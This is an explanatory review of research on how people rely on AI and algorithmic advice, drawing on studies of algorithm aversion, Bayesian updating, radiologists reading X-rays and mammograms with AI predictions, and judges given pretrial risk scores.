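| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection but want a human for tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Jackson Lu, one of Qin's co-authors, explains there that people see themselves as unique and doubt that a machine can grasp their situation. This suggests that presenting algorithms as taking individual characteristics into account could reduce aversion, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) mentions earlier research that tried this.

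The framework describes average results better than it predicts the result of a particular study. Even for impersonal tasks at which AI seemed more capable, the researchers expected four out of five new studies to find results between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find aversion. Judging romantic attraction is a very personal task, yet Logg's participants preferred the algorithm. The studies date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

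Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of AI was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. People may therefore use AI less than their stated attitudes suggest.

### Doubting the algorithm or disliking it

Someone who avoids an algorithm may think it less accurate, or she may dislike using it whatever its accuracy. Better information should help with the first and do little about the second. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, set out a model that separates the two. A person judges a piece of work by combining what she expected from its source with what she can see of its quality. She accepts the work if

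expected quality ≥ c,

where c is her dislike of using that source.

Suppose she expects work of quality 4 from a program and 6 from a person, and an answer looks like a 6. If she weights her expectation and what she sees equally, she rates the answer 5 if it came from the program and 6 if it came from the person. If she can check the answer more closely and gives what she sees nine tenths of the weight, the ratings are 5.8 and 6, so the gap nearly disappears. Her dislike c stays the same however closely she checks, so aversion that remains when she has good information is a matter of taste.

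Antoniou tested the model by asking people to judge whether five answers to economics questions were correct. Some questions were factual and others left room for opinion, and participants read that the answers came from human economists or from chatbots. They did not systematically favour the answers attributed to economists, so the study found no aversion for the model to explain. But marking a chatbot's answer as correct is a smaller commitment than risking one's own money or a patient's health on it.

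Other evidence points to both causes. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Castelo and others in which people's willingness to rely on an algorithm depended more on how effective they thought it was than on how uneasy it made them. Antoniou cites an experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf in which people used an algorithm more when given information about its performance, though still less than they should have.

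Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) took a more direct approach in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tracking people's beliefs about an AI as they worked with it. They had 240 Americans check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, with ten rounds of each. In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw whether the AI was right and estimated its chance of being right next time. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures.

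They compared each change of belief with Bayes' rule. How far an ideal Bayesian moves depends on how firm her starting belief is, which one can express as a number n of answers she might already have seen. After the first new answer, her estimate should move by

(result − estimate)/(n + 1),

where the result is 100 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose she puts the AI's accuracy at 60 percent, as firmly as if she had seen nine answers. One correct answer should then raise her estimate by 40/10, or 4 points. To find n, the researchers asked participants in advance what they would believe if the next answer were right, and if it were wrong.

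Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as their own answers to those questions implied they should. This does not fit the idea that one visible mistake destroys people's trust in a machine. It also does not fit Augenblick and colleagues' finding that people tend to react too strongly to weak evidence, since a single answer is weak evidence of accuracy. Whether people react too strongly or too weakly seems to depend on the setting.

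Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. If a participant's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, her first estimate for the next was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues regard this as a departure from Bayes' rule, because the tasks were unrelated. That is debatable, since the same AI did all three tasks and its performance on one could be evidence about its general quality. Either way, someone who has watched a chatbot answer 90 percent of picture questions correctly may trust it too much on grammar.

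People delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves, but they responded less strongly than the rational-actor model predicts. The researchers estimate that going from certainty that the AI will be wrong to certainty that it will be right multiplies the odds of delegating by about seven. A person who delegated 25 percent of the time in the first case would do so only 69 percent of the time in the second, even though accuracy affected their bonus. Some of this shortfall is probably due to noise in how people report beliefs, and some may be due to a wish to do the task themselves.

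### Several AI advisers that agree

A user can now put the same question to several AI systems at once. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), people in Japan each made 50 predictions about strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI models, and then answered again. Each model was right in exactly 70 percent of cases, compared with 64 percent for people's first answers.

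People gave better final answers with three advisers than with one when predicting incomes (74 compared with 71 percent correct) and dating (68 compared with 64 percent). Predictions about reoffending did not improve significantly, and five advisers were no better than three. Whether the advisers agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table covers panels of three whose majority disagreed with the participant's first answer.

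| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the panel's answer when all three agreed | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Switched when the panel split two to one | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Kept a correct answer against a unanimous panel | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept a correct answer against a split panel | 60% | 75% | 65% |

Giving more weight to a unanimous panel makes sense if the advisers' errors are independent. Each adviser's odds of being right are 7 to 3, so the odds when all three agree would be 343 to 27. If a person who is right 64 percent of the time first gave a different answer, the panel should still be right in 88 percent of such cases. But these advisers were variants of one type of model, trained on the same 500 cases, so they tended to make the same mistakes. When people disagreed with a unanimous panel in the income task, they switched to its answer 84 percent of the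 time and ended up right only 57 percent of the time. They kept their own answer in the other 16 percent of cases, so the panel can have been right in at most 73 percent (57 plus 16).

Correlation neglect is treating sources that tend to make the same errors as if they were independent, the same mistake as counting a blood test twice. A hospital that buys three diagnostic programs should find out how often they are wrong together before it treats their agreement as a second and third opinion.

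### When the AI predicts the user's own choice

The algorithms discussed so far predicted facts about other people or places. An AI can also predict what its user will do, which raises Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory that Robert Nozick published in 1969. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) turned the problem into an experiment with real money.

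Participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A held one dollar. Participants learned that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held three dollars if the AI had predicted they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents could no longer change.

In the first study, 41 percent of people told about an AI left the guaranteed dollar, compared with 26 percent of those told that a random wheel had filled Box B. In a larger second study, the shares were 42 to 45 percent with an AI and 15 percent with a random device. Overall, mentioning an AI multiplied the odds of leaving the dollar by 3.4, although the AI had predicted nothing and participants had no information about its accuracy. Naito and Shirado calculate that this behaviour cut average earnings by 11 percent if Box B is always full, because people who leave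 the dollar get 3 dollars instead of 4, and by 43 percent if it is always empty, because they get nothing instead of 1.

Decision theorists disagree about whether leaving the dollar is a mistake. According to causal decision theory, a person should consider only what her choice can cause. Box B is already full or empty, so she should take both boxes, which gives her a dollar more either way. According to evidential decision theory, she should treat her choice as evidence about what the AI predicted. This replaces the probability of each state in the standard formula, p(s), with its probability given her action, p(s|x). If the AI predicts correctly with probability q, taking only Box B is worth 3q and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − q), so she should leave the dollar if q is above two thirds.

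Supporters of the evidential theory point out that if the predictor is good, the people who leave the dollar end up richer. Causal theorists reply that those people were lucky in what they found in Box B, and that every one of them could have had another dollar. They also give examples in which following the evidence seems absurd. In one, a gene causes both a desire to smoke and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking would be evidence that one lacks the gene, but it would not prevent cancer. Some evidential theorists answer that a smoker already knows about her desire, so she learns nothing more from whether she acts on it. The disagreement is about which probabilities to use in calculating expected utility, and no experiment on what people do can settle it.

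In the experiment, many participants did not follow the evidential theory very closely. Those in the second study who faced an AI thought, on average, that it was right about 62 percent of the time. At that accuracy, Box B alone is worth $1.86 and both boxes are worth $2.14, so both theories recommend taking both. Individual estimates varied, but people who left the dollar did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took it did. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in whether they treated their choice as tied to the prediction, which fits participants' own explanations. When a random wheel filled the box, 15 to 26 percent left the dollar, which is a mistake on either theory, so some of those who faced an AI were probably confused too.

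Experience weakened the effect but did not remove it. In a version with five rounds, one group faced an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes, so anyone who left the dollar got nothing and saw that the prediction was wrong. In the last round, 31 percent still left it. Predictions by human experts also had the effect. In imagined situations such as a job interview, 37 percent made the equivalent choice when a human expert had predicted their behaviour, 27 percent when an AI had, and 11 percent when nobody had.

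### Trust ratings and what people do

Naito and Shirado also asked participants how they felt about AI, and the answers did not predict who left the dollar. Questionnaires are a common way to find out whether people trust a system, partly because they are cheap. But what people say often differs from what they do, and not only with machines. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) cites research in which physicians did not always prescribe the treatments they said they preferred.

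Tsuchiya and Baba's participants rated the pressure they felt from the AI advisers between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Yet they were about twice as likely to change their answers when three advisers agreed as when the advisers split. They may have switched because agreement seemed informative rather than because they felt pushed. Still, no one could have predicted from the low ratings how often they abandoned correct answers. The researchers also compared switching with ratings of pressure and of the AI's intelligence in each of nine groups. Only 3 of the 18 correlations were statistically significant, though groups of about 30 people are too small to detect weak ones.

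A questionnaire can help to predict who will rely on a new system at first, but it cannot show whether they will rely on it in the right cases. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who scored one point higher on a five-point measure of general trust in automation initially estimated the AI's accuracy to be about 8 points higher, and they also delegated more.

In the earlier example, a doctor and a program disagree in 38 of 100 cases, and the program is right in 24 of those. A doctor who always follows the program gets 80 cases right. A doctor who follows it in 20 of those 24 cases and overrules it in 10 of the 14 where it is wrong gets 86 right. Both might tick "agree" beside "I trust the system", so a hospital that approved the program based on those answers would not know whether its doctors always followed the program or sometimes overruled it.

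The hospital could test how well staff use the program's advice by giving them past cases with known outcomes, including some that the program got wrong, and recording their answers before and after they see the advice. The most important figures are the share of correct advice that staff accept and the share of wrong advice that they reject. If the hospital also wants to ask about trust, a question such as "How many of the next 100 cases will the program get right?" is better than a rating from 1 to 5, because the hospital can compare the answers with the program's record. It should repeat the test after a few months of use, when staff have seen the program make mistakes.

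## Radiologists reading X-rays with AI predictions

Radiologists have worked with AI predictions for years, and researchers can check their readings against those of other specialists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 professional radiologists predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists' readings did not improve on average, although under the rational-actor model they should have, because the predictions were free and the radiologists could discount them as they saw fit.

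The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospital system. They estimated the probability that the patient had each condition and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw the X-ray either alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. The AI, CheXpert, based its predictions only on the X-ray.

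Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment in three ways, because a radiologist who sees a patient twice may remember the first reading:

| Radiologists | Patients each | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | Each patient once, 15 under each of the four conditions |
| 33 | 60 | Each patient under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
| 35 | 50 | Each patient without the AI, then again with it |

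Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, five chest specialists at another hospital read every case. The researchers counted a condition as present if the average probability the specialists gave it was above 50 percent, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that standard. The main results cover two broad X-ray findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest.

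### When the predictions helped

The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. A statistical formula combining a radiologist's reading with the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86 percent of them, so the radiologists' readings contained information that the AI's predictions lacked.

Seeing the AI's prediction narrowed the gap between radiologists' probability estimates and the AI's by about 18 percent, but their average accuracy stayed the same and they took about 4 percent longer. Seeing the patient's clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

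The flat average combines gains and losses. Readings improved when the AI gave a probability close to zero and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. The AI also improved the readings of radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that a condition was absent. The results were similar in all three versions of the experiment. Offering some radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation.

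Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed the same radiologists on all 15 findings for which the AI gave predictions. They were right 90.6 percent of the time with the AI and 90.1 percent without it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the AI, although this link was weaker in several alternative analyses.

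### Counting one shadow twice

To describe what the radiologists did wrong, Agarwal and colleagues use Bayes' rule in logarithms, which turns its multiplication into addition:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(own odds).

"Own odds" are the odds a radiologist would give without the AI. The weight she puts on the AI's evidence is b, and the weight she puts on her own is d. An ideal Bayesian has b = d = 1. A radiologist shows automation neglect if b is smaller than d, and automation bias if b is larger than d.

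A radiologist can also use the wrong likelihood ratio. The right one accounts for what she has already seen in the X-ray. If she treats the AI's prediction as separate evidence, she makes a mistake that Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect, a broader form of correlation neglect.

Suppose a patient has a 50 percent chance of having a condition before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds at 4 to 1, or 80 percent. The AI also gives 80 percent. If its prediction rests entirely on the same shadow, she has learned nothing from it and should stay at 4 to 1. If she treats the two judgements as independent, she multiplies 4 by 4 and arrives at 16 to 1, or 94 percent. The error is smaller if she gives the AI only a quarter of its full weight. She then multiplies 4 by the fourth root of 4, about 1.4, and arrives at 5.7 to 1, or 85 percent.

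### Why underweighting is the safer mistake

A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight, but makes no other mistake, still benefits from it. Suppose her own odds are 1 to 2 and she recommends treatment when the odds are better than even. She gives the AI's new evidence half weight, which means taking the square root of its likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 9, the correct odds are 4.5 to 1. She gets 1.5 to 1 and recommends treatment, as she should. If the ratio is 3, the correct odds are 1.5 to 1, but she gets only 0.87 to 1 and does not recommend it. She has missed a chance to correct her decision, but has done no worse than she would have without the AI. Her estimate always moves in the right direction and never too far, so any change of mind is for the better. (The proof requires her to give her own evidence full weight.)

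Ignoring the overlap can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. In the experiment, the two main findings were each present in about 15 percent of cases on average, so an AI prediction of 40 percent, taken alone, is evidence that a finding is present, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.8. Suppose the radiologist has studied the X-ray and puts the probability at 30 percent. Among patients who look like this to her, the AI may usually predict much higher than 40 percent when the finding is present, so that a prediction of 40 percent is twice as likely for a patient without the finding as for one with it. Her estimate should then fall to 18 percent. If she ignores the overlap, it rises to 37 percent even if she gives the AI only a quarter of its full weight.

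That difference could change whether the patient gets follow-up. The radiologists' recommendations implied that they typically considered a missed finding twice as bad as a false alarm, which makes follow-up worthwhile when the probability of a finding is above one third. Without the AI, this radiologist would correctly have recommended no follow-up.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what ignoring the overlap would do to a radiologist who gave the AI full weight:

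| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Observed change in average error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves her the right way, and not too far | 25% | 9.5 points lower |
| Moves her the right way, but too far | 52% | 3.2 points higher |
| Moves her the wrong way | 23% | 4.2 points higher |

Weighted by their shares, these changes almost cancel out, which is why the average barely moved.

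### How much weight the radiologists gave the AI

In the best-fitting version of the formula, radiologists ignored the overlap and gave a weight of 0.26 to the AI's evidence and 0.88 to their own. Versions in which they allowed for the overlap fitted significantly worse. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists raised their probabilities on average, but an ideal Bayesian would have lowered them.

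Fear of being sued might also make radiologists reluctant to lower a probability. In the extreme case, they would report the higher of their own estimate and the AI's. But they did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, so this rule fits the data less well.

The weights are less certain, because they depend on the radiologists' stated probabilities being accurate. Someone who says "80 percent" may be right only half the time. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced each stated probability with the actual frequency of the finding among similar readings, the weights became 0.60 and 0.64. There was still evidence that radiologists ignore overlap, but the evidence that they favour their own judgement over the AI's mostly disappeared, since the two weights are nearly equal. The researchers also had not registered this part of the analysis in advance.

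The AI's effect varied widely among radiologists, and 48 percent of them did better on average with it. A hospital that told all its radiologists to trust the AI more, or told them all to trust it less, would therefore be giving some of them the wrong advice.

### Dividing the cases

If radiologists are bad at combining an AI's prediction with their own reading of an X-ray, a hospital might do better to keep the two separate. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether each case should be decided by the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They based this on the AI's prediction, the cost of a missed diagnosis and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time.

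For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than 100 dollars, because a radiologist's reading then costs more than it is worth. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should take more cases, up to 51 percent, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. When the AI's prediction was close to zero, the AI alone did better than radiologists who saw its prediction. Radiologists did better than the AI when it was uncertain.

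Radiologists who combined evidence as ideal Bayesians would need a different arrangement, in which they saw the AI's prediction for every case they read. Even if a missed diagnosis cost 10,000 dollars, the AI would decide only 21 percent of cases alone. Training radiologists to combine evidence better could therefore be worth a lot.

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued in an editorial that radiologists and AI should have separate roles. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

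The calculation treats one finding at a time, but a chest X-ray can show several. If the AI's predictions have high confidence for the lungs but low confidence for the heart, a radiologist still has to look at the image, so the hospital saves little of her time. Radiologists might also read differently once they knew that the AI had already handled the easy cases.

### Following advice that is wrong

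Studies of mammography, by contrast, have found strong automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions they thought came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
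|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

These figures compare good advice with bad advice, not with no advice, so the gap includes both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and wrong unusually often.

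AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with an AI, then with an AI that also highlighted the areas behind its recommendation. The researchers secretly shifted 30 percent of the recommendations by one grade. Without highlighting, radiologists followed 36 percent of these wrong recommendations when they saw the AI's answer first, and 34 percent when they read the image first. With highlighting, they followed 18 and 17 percent. But the highlighting always came in the last session, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

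Real AI errors can also affect readers' performance. In July 2026 a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham published a study of ten readers using a commercial AI, which AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers typically caught 39 percent of such cases, compared with 71 percent when they had read the same cases unaided six weeks earlier. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second. But when the AI had wrongly flagged healthy women, readers correctly cleared 39 percent of them, up from 21 percent unaided. This improvement is hard to describe as deference to the AI. The AI attached a score to each flag, and a low score may have reassured readers.

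Advice can also change a doctor's treatment decision without changing how she grades the image, so an experiment that records only grades would miss the effect. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested trainee radiologists with misleading estimates of cancer risk. In 19 percent of the cases they had graded correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate.

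### How both results can be true

Agarwal's formula compares the weight a radiologist gives the AI with the weight she gives her own evidence, across all the cases she reads. The mammography studies count how often she follows wrong advice from the AI. She can do this often even if she gives the AI too little weight overall.

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 40 percent, and the AI's prediction is new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20. If she gives that evidence a weight of 0.26 instead of the full weight of 1, she ends up at 59 percent, far below the correct 93 percent. Yet she has changed her answer from no to yes. If the AI is wrong in this case, a study that counts wrong answers would record her change as automation bias.

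The planted errors also came from sources the radiologists had reason to trust. In Dratsch's experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Under the beta formula that online markets use to rate sellers, this record gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next suggestion is right. If a radiologist is right 80 percent of the time and her errors are independent of the AI's, then when the two disagree, the odds are 11 to 4 in favour of the AI. She should follow it unless she is unusually confident in her own reading. The researchers then made the AI much less reliable, which the radiologists could discover only by noticing its errors. Agarwal's radiologists saw fifty examples of the AI's output and a summary of its accuracy, which presented the AI less favourably.

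Whether advice does more good than harm depends on how often it is wrong. In the Milan experiment, radiologists were 3.9 percentage points more accurate on the unaltered cases with the AI and its highlighting than without any AI. On the altered cases, about 17.5 percent of their decisions followed the planted error. If all of those decisions would otherwise have been correct, the AI does more harm than good once planted errors exceed about 18 percent of cases. Under the same assumption, the AI lowers overall accuracy by about 2.5 points when 30 percent of cases contain planted errors, as in the experiment, and raises it by about 2.8 points when 5 percent do. Radiologists who often follow bad advice can therefore still benefit from the AI overall in a hospital where bad advice is rare.

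The form of the advice may also matter. CheXpert gave a probability, which showed radiologists when a prediction was uncertain, but a single suggested grade does not show this. Planted errors can fall on easy cases, whereas a real AI makes more of its mistakes on images that are hard for people too.

The order in which radiologists see the image and the advice seems to explain less. In Milan, reading the image first lowered the rate of following bad advice by only two percentage points. In Agarwal's experiment, the AI's prediction had about the same average effect whether radiologists saw it with the X-ray or after a first reading.

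Whether the images are of the breast or the chest does not fully explain the difference. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for sonographers, describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

### A reasonable but mistaken picture of the AI

These radiologists' behaviour could still fit the rational-actor model if they obey Bayes' rule but have the wrong beliefs about the AI. Agarwal and colleagues leave this possibility open. Given her beliefs, a radiologist who underestimates the AI's accuracy is right to give its predictions little weight, and one who thinks it uses different features of the image than she does is right to treat them as a second opinion.

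Such beliefs would be understandable. Before starting, the radiologists had to confirm that the AI used only the X-ray, so they knew that both judgements came from the same image, but not how far the two overlapped. To learn that, a radiologist would have to compare her own readings, the AI's predictions and the correct answers over many cases, and neither the training nor ordinary hospital work provides this. In a survey after the experiment, only 16 percent considered the AI inaccurate.

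This defence upholds Bayes' rule, but it doesn't show that free information is harmless. Good's theorem concerns the results a person expects given her own probabilities. If those probabilities are wrong, free information can still make her decisions worse.

The two explanations lead to different remedies. If radiologists misunderstand the AI, showing them their own record beside the AI's and the correct answers should bring their weights close to those of an ideal Bayesian. If they cannot combine overlapping evidence even when they know how much it overlaps, a program should combine it for them. A radiologist could enter her probability before seeing the AI's, and the program could then calculate a combined figure. Agarwal and colleagues warn that radiologists might respond strategically, for instance by exaggerating their probabilities to get the result they want.

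### Trusting too much or in the wrong cases

A radiologist can follow the AI as often as she should but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues separate this mistake from relying on the AI too often or too rarely in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They use the ideal decision-maker described earlier, who follows the AI as often as the real person does, and two other points of comparison. The *baseline* is the better of the scores the person and the AI would each get alone. The *benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right.

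In the earlier example, a doctor is right in 70 of 100 cases, a program is right in 80, and they disagree in 38. Suppose an ideal decision-maker would follow the program in 26 of the disagreements and get 88 of the 100 cases right, while the doctor follows it in 30 and gets 82 right. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the program in 30 disagreements would get 86 right.

| | Cases right |
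|---|---|
| Baseline (the program alone) | 80 |
| The real doctor | 82 |
| Ideal choice, following the program 30 times | 86 |
| Benchmark (ideal choice, following it 26 times) | 88 |

The doctor gained two of the eight cases that combining the two judgements could have gained. She lost two by following the program too often (*reliance loss*) and four by following it in the wrong cases (*discrimination loss*). Telling her to be more sceptical would address only the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

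Guo and colleagues applied this method to published experiments and reinterpreted some of the results. In one experiment, people answered questions from the US law school admission test with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them rely on it too much. People did over-rely on it, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker could barely improve on it, so the experiment could not show whether people and machines work well together.

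The radiology experiment also showed that radiologists who weighed all their information perfectly would be much more accurate than most are now, but only a little more accurate than the AI alone. Accuracy here means the chance of giving a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with a finding than to one without. That chance was 85 percent for the AI and 88 percent for the best statistical combination of the AI and a radiologist.

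### Limits of the X-ray experiment

The claim that the AI beat 78 percent of the radiologists depends on using the five specialists' readings as the standard. Agarwal and colleagues also built a standard from the participants' own readings, excluding those of the radiologist being judged. By that standard the AI was about average, better than 43 to 48 percent of them. The estimated effect of the AI's help on average error also varies with the standard, from a reduction of 0.6 percentage points to an increase of 1.9. The finding of no large benefit is therefore more secure than the AI's ranking, which doesn't by itself justify a hospital handing over half its cases to the AI.

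CheXpert dates from 2019 and cannot read a patient's history. A newer system that can read it would probably be more accurate, but its predictions would also overlap more with what the radiologist knows, so ignoring the overlap could become a more serious mistake. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open whether their results apply to generative AI, such as programs that draft reports.

The radiologists prepared with only written instructions, a video, the fifty examples and some practice cases. About 60 percent had used an AI tool for radiology before, but most used this one in a single session. Only the group of 33 used it over multiple sessions, four in all, at least two weeks apart.

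### AI in hospitals and screening programmes

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over five years as they used an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of its flags in the first year and 12 percent by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them properly. Death rates among patients stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring, but wrong diagnoses may have been too rare to noticeably change those rates.

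To tell the two explanations apart, a hospital could have specialists re-read a random sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's answer. Radiologists who had learned would accept more of the correct flags while still rejecting the false ones, whereas those who had stopped checking would accept more of both. The average also hides large differences between individuals. Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the flags while others accepted nearly all.

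Trials in breast screening are more encouraging than the experiments with planted errors. In *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without a commercial AI. With the AI, they were about 4 percent better at ranking cancers above healthy cases, and they looked longer at the suspicious areas. The share of cancers they caught and their number of false alarms did not change significantly.

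The largest randomised test, Sweden's MASAI trial, involved more than 100,000 women. The AI sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest, with the AI's marks to help. Radiologists found 29 percent more cancers this way, with 44 percent fewer readings, than under the usual practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial tested the sorting and the marks together, so it cannot show how well the radiologists weighed the marks. Much of the benefit may have come from the sorting, which does not require radiologists to combine the AI's judgement with their own.

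## Judges given risk scores for defendants

A judge who disregards a prediction about a defendant may be considering more than the predicted risk. She may think a 19-year-old deserves another chance, or worry about the headlines if she releases him and he commits a crime. By contrast, a radiologist who disregards a good AI prediction about an X-ray is probably making a mistake, because the radiologist and the program are answering the same question.

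American courts use risk scores mainly before trial, to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again if released, and at sentencing, to predict whether he will commit another crime once free. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) lists 27 states that use scores at sentencing and six more where at least one county uses or permits them.

### From a prediction to a recommendation

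Most scores come from a checklist. Albright (2025) reports in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that more than 40 US counties use one called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It adds up points for nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal record. It rates the risks of a missed court date and a new offence on six levels each, and flags a high risk of violence. A local formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation, such as cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit money before going free.

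Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a policy choice. Kentucky's pretrial checklist gave each defendant up to 24 points. From June 2011, a state law recommended release without money bail for anyone with fewer than 14 points, which covered 90 percent of cases. Judges had previously granted such release only 32 percent of the time. To match that rate with the same predictions, the state would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points.

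States have generally made risk scores advisory, according to *Judging Risk*, so the judge decides how much weight to give them. In Kentucky, a court officer told the judge the defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high) and any recommendation over the phone. The judge could override the recommendation with a reason as short as "flight risk".

### Outcomes seen only for the released

To find out whether a judge was right to overrule a score, a researcher needs to know what the defendant would have done if released. Court records show this only for defendants who were released. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score, and a judge releases 40 of them, of whom 12 (30 percent) commit an offence. The rate for all 100 could be anything from 12 percent, if none of the other 60 would have offended, to 72 percent, if all of them would. The researcher cannot assume that the 60 resemble the 40,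 because the judge may have detained them for reasons missing from the data, such as a threat to a witness. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Researchers can use differences between judges to estimate what share of defendants would offend if all were released. If a court assigns cases almost at random, all its judges face a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 percent of defendants and 12 percent of those released offend, while a lenient judge releases 90 percent and 14 percent of those released offend. Extending the line through these two points to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 15 percent for the whole group. The estimate is more reliable if some judges release nearly everyone.

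Another solution is to decide at random whether the judge sees the score. For example, a judge might see it for one group of 1,000 defendants but not for a similar group. Without the score, she requires bail from 250, and 150 of the others offend. With it, she requires bail from 270, and 140 of the others offend. Because the groups are alike, the score must have led her to require bail from 10 more people who would have offended and 10 more who would not, preventing 10 mistakes and causing 10 others. Researchers can work this out without knowing how many of the people on bail would have offended in total.

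Neither method corrects errors in the records. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and the number of arrests depends partly on how many police are looking for crime. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) therefore put more trust in studies of missed court dates.

### Simple scores and complex ones

Researchers often measure a risk score's accuracy by how often it ranks someone who later offends above someone who doesn't. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose accuracy ranged from 64 to 73 percent. The figure for Virginia's sentencing score was only 58 percent, probably because it covers people convicted of similar, low-level offences, who are hard to tell apart.

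More complicated methods have added little. Stevenson and Doleac built a rival score for Virginia using a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. It used more information than the official score did, including race, and reached 59 percent. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that in a large mid-Atlantic city, a machine-learning model would lower pretrial misconduct by only 0.4 percentage points compared with the court's points system. This is probably because the inputs are few and simple, mostly age, charges and past convictions. Katsikopoulos and Canellas, in *Decoding human behavior with big data?*, argue that complex algorithms have been less accurate than simple rules in bail decisions, but the results from Virginia and the mid-Atlantic city suggest that complexity has a very small advantage.

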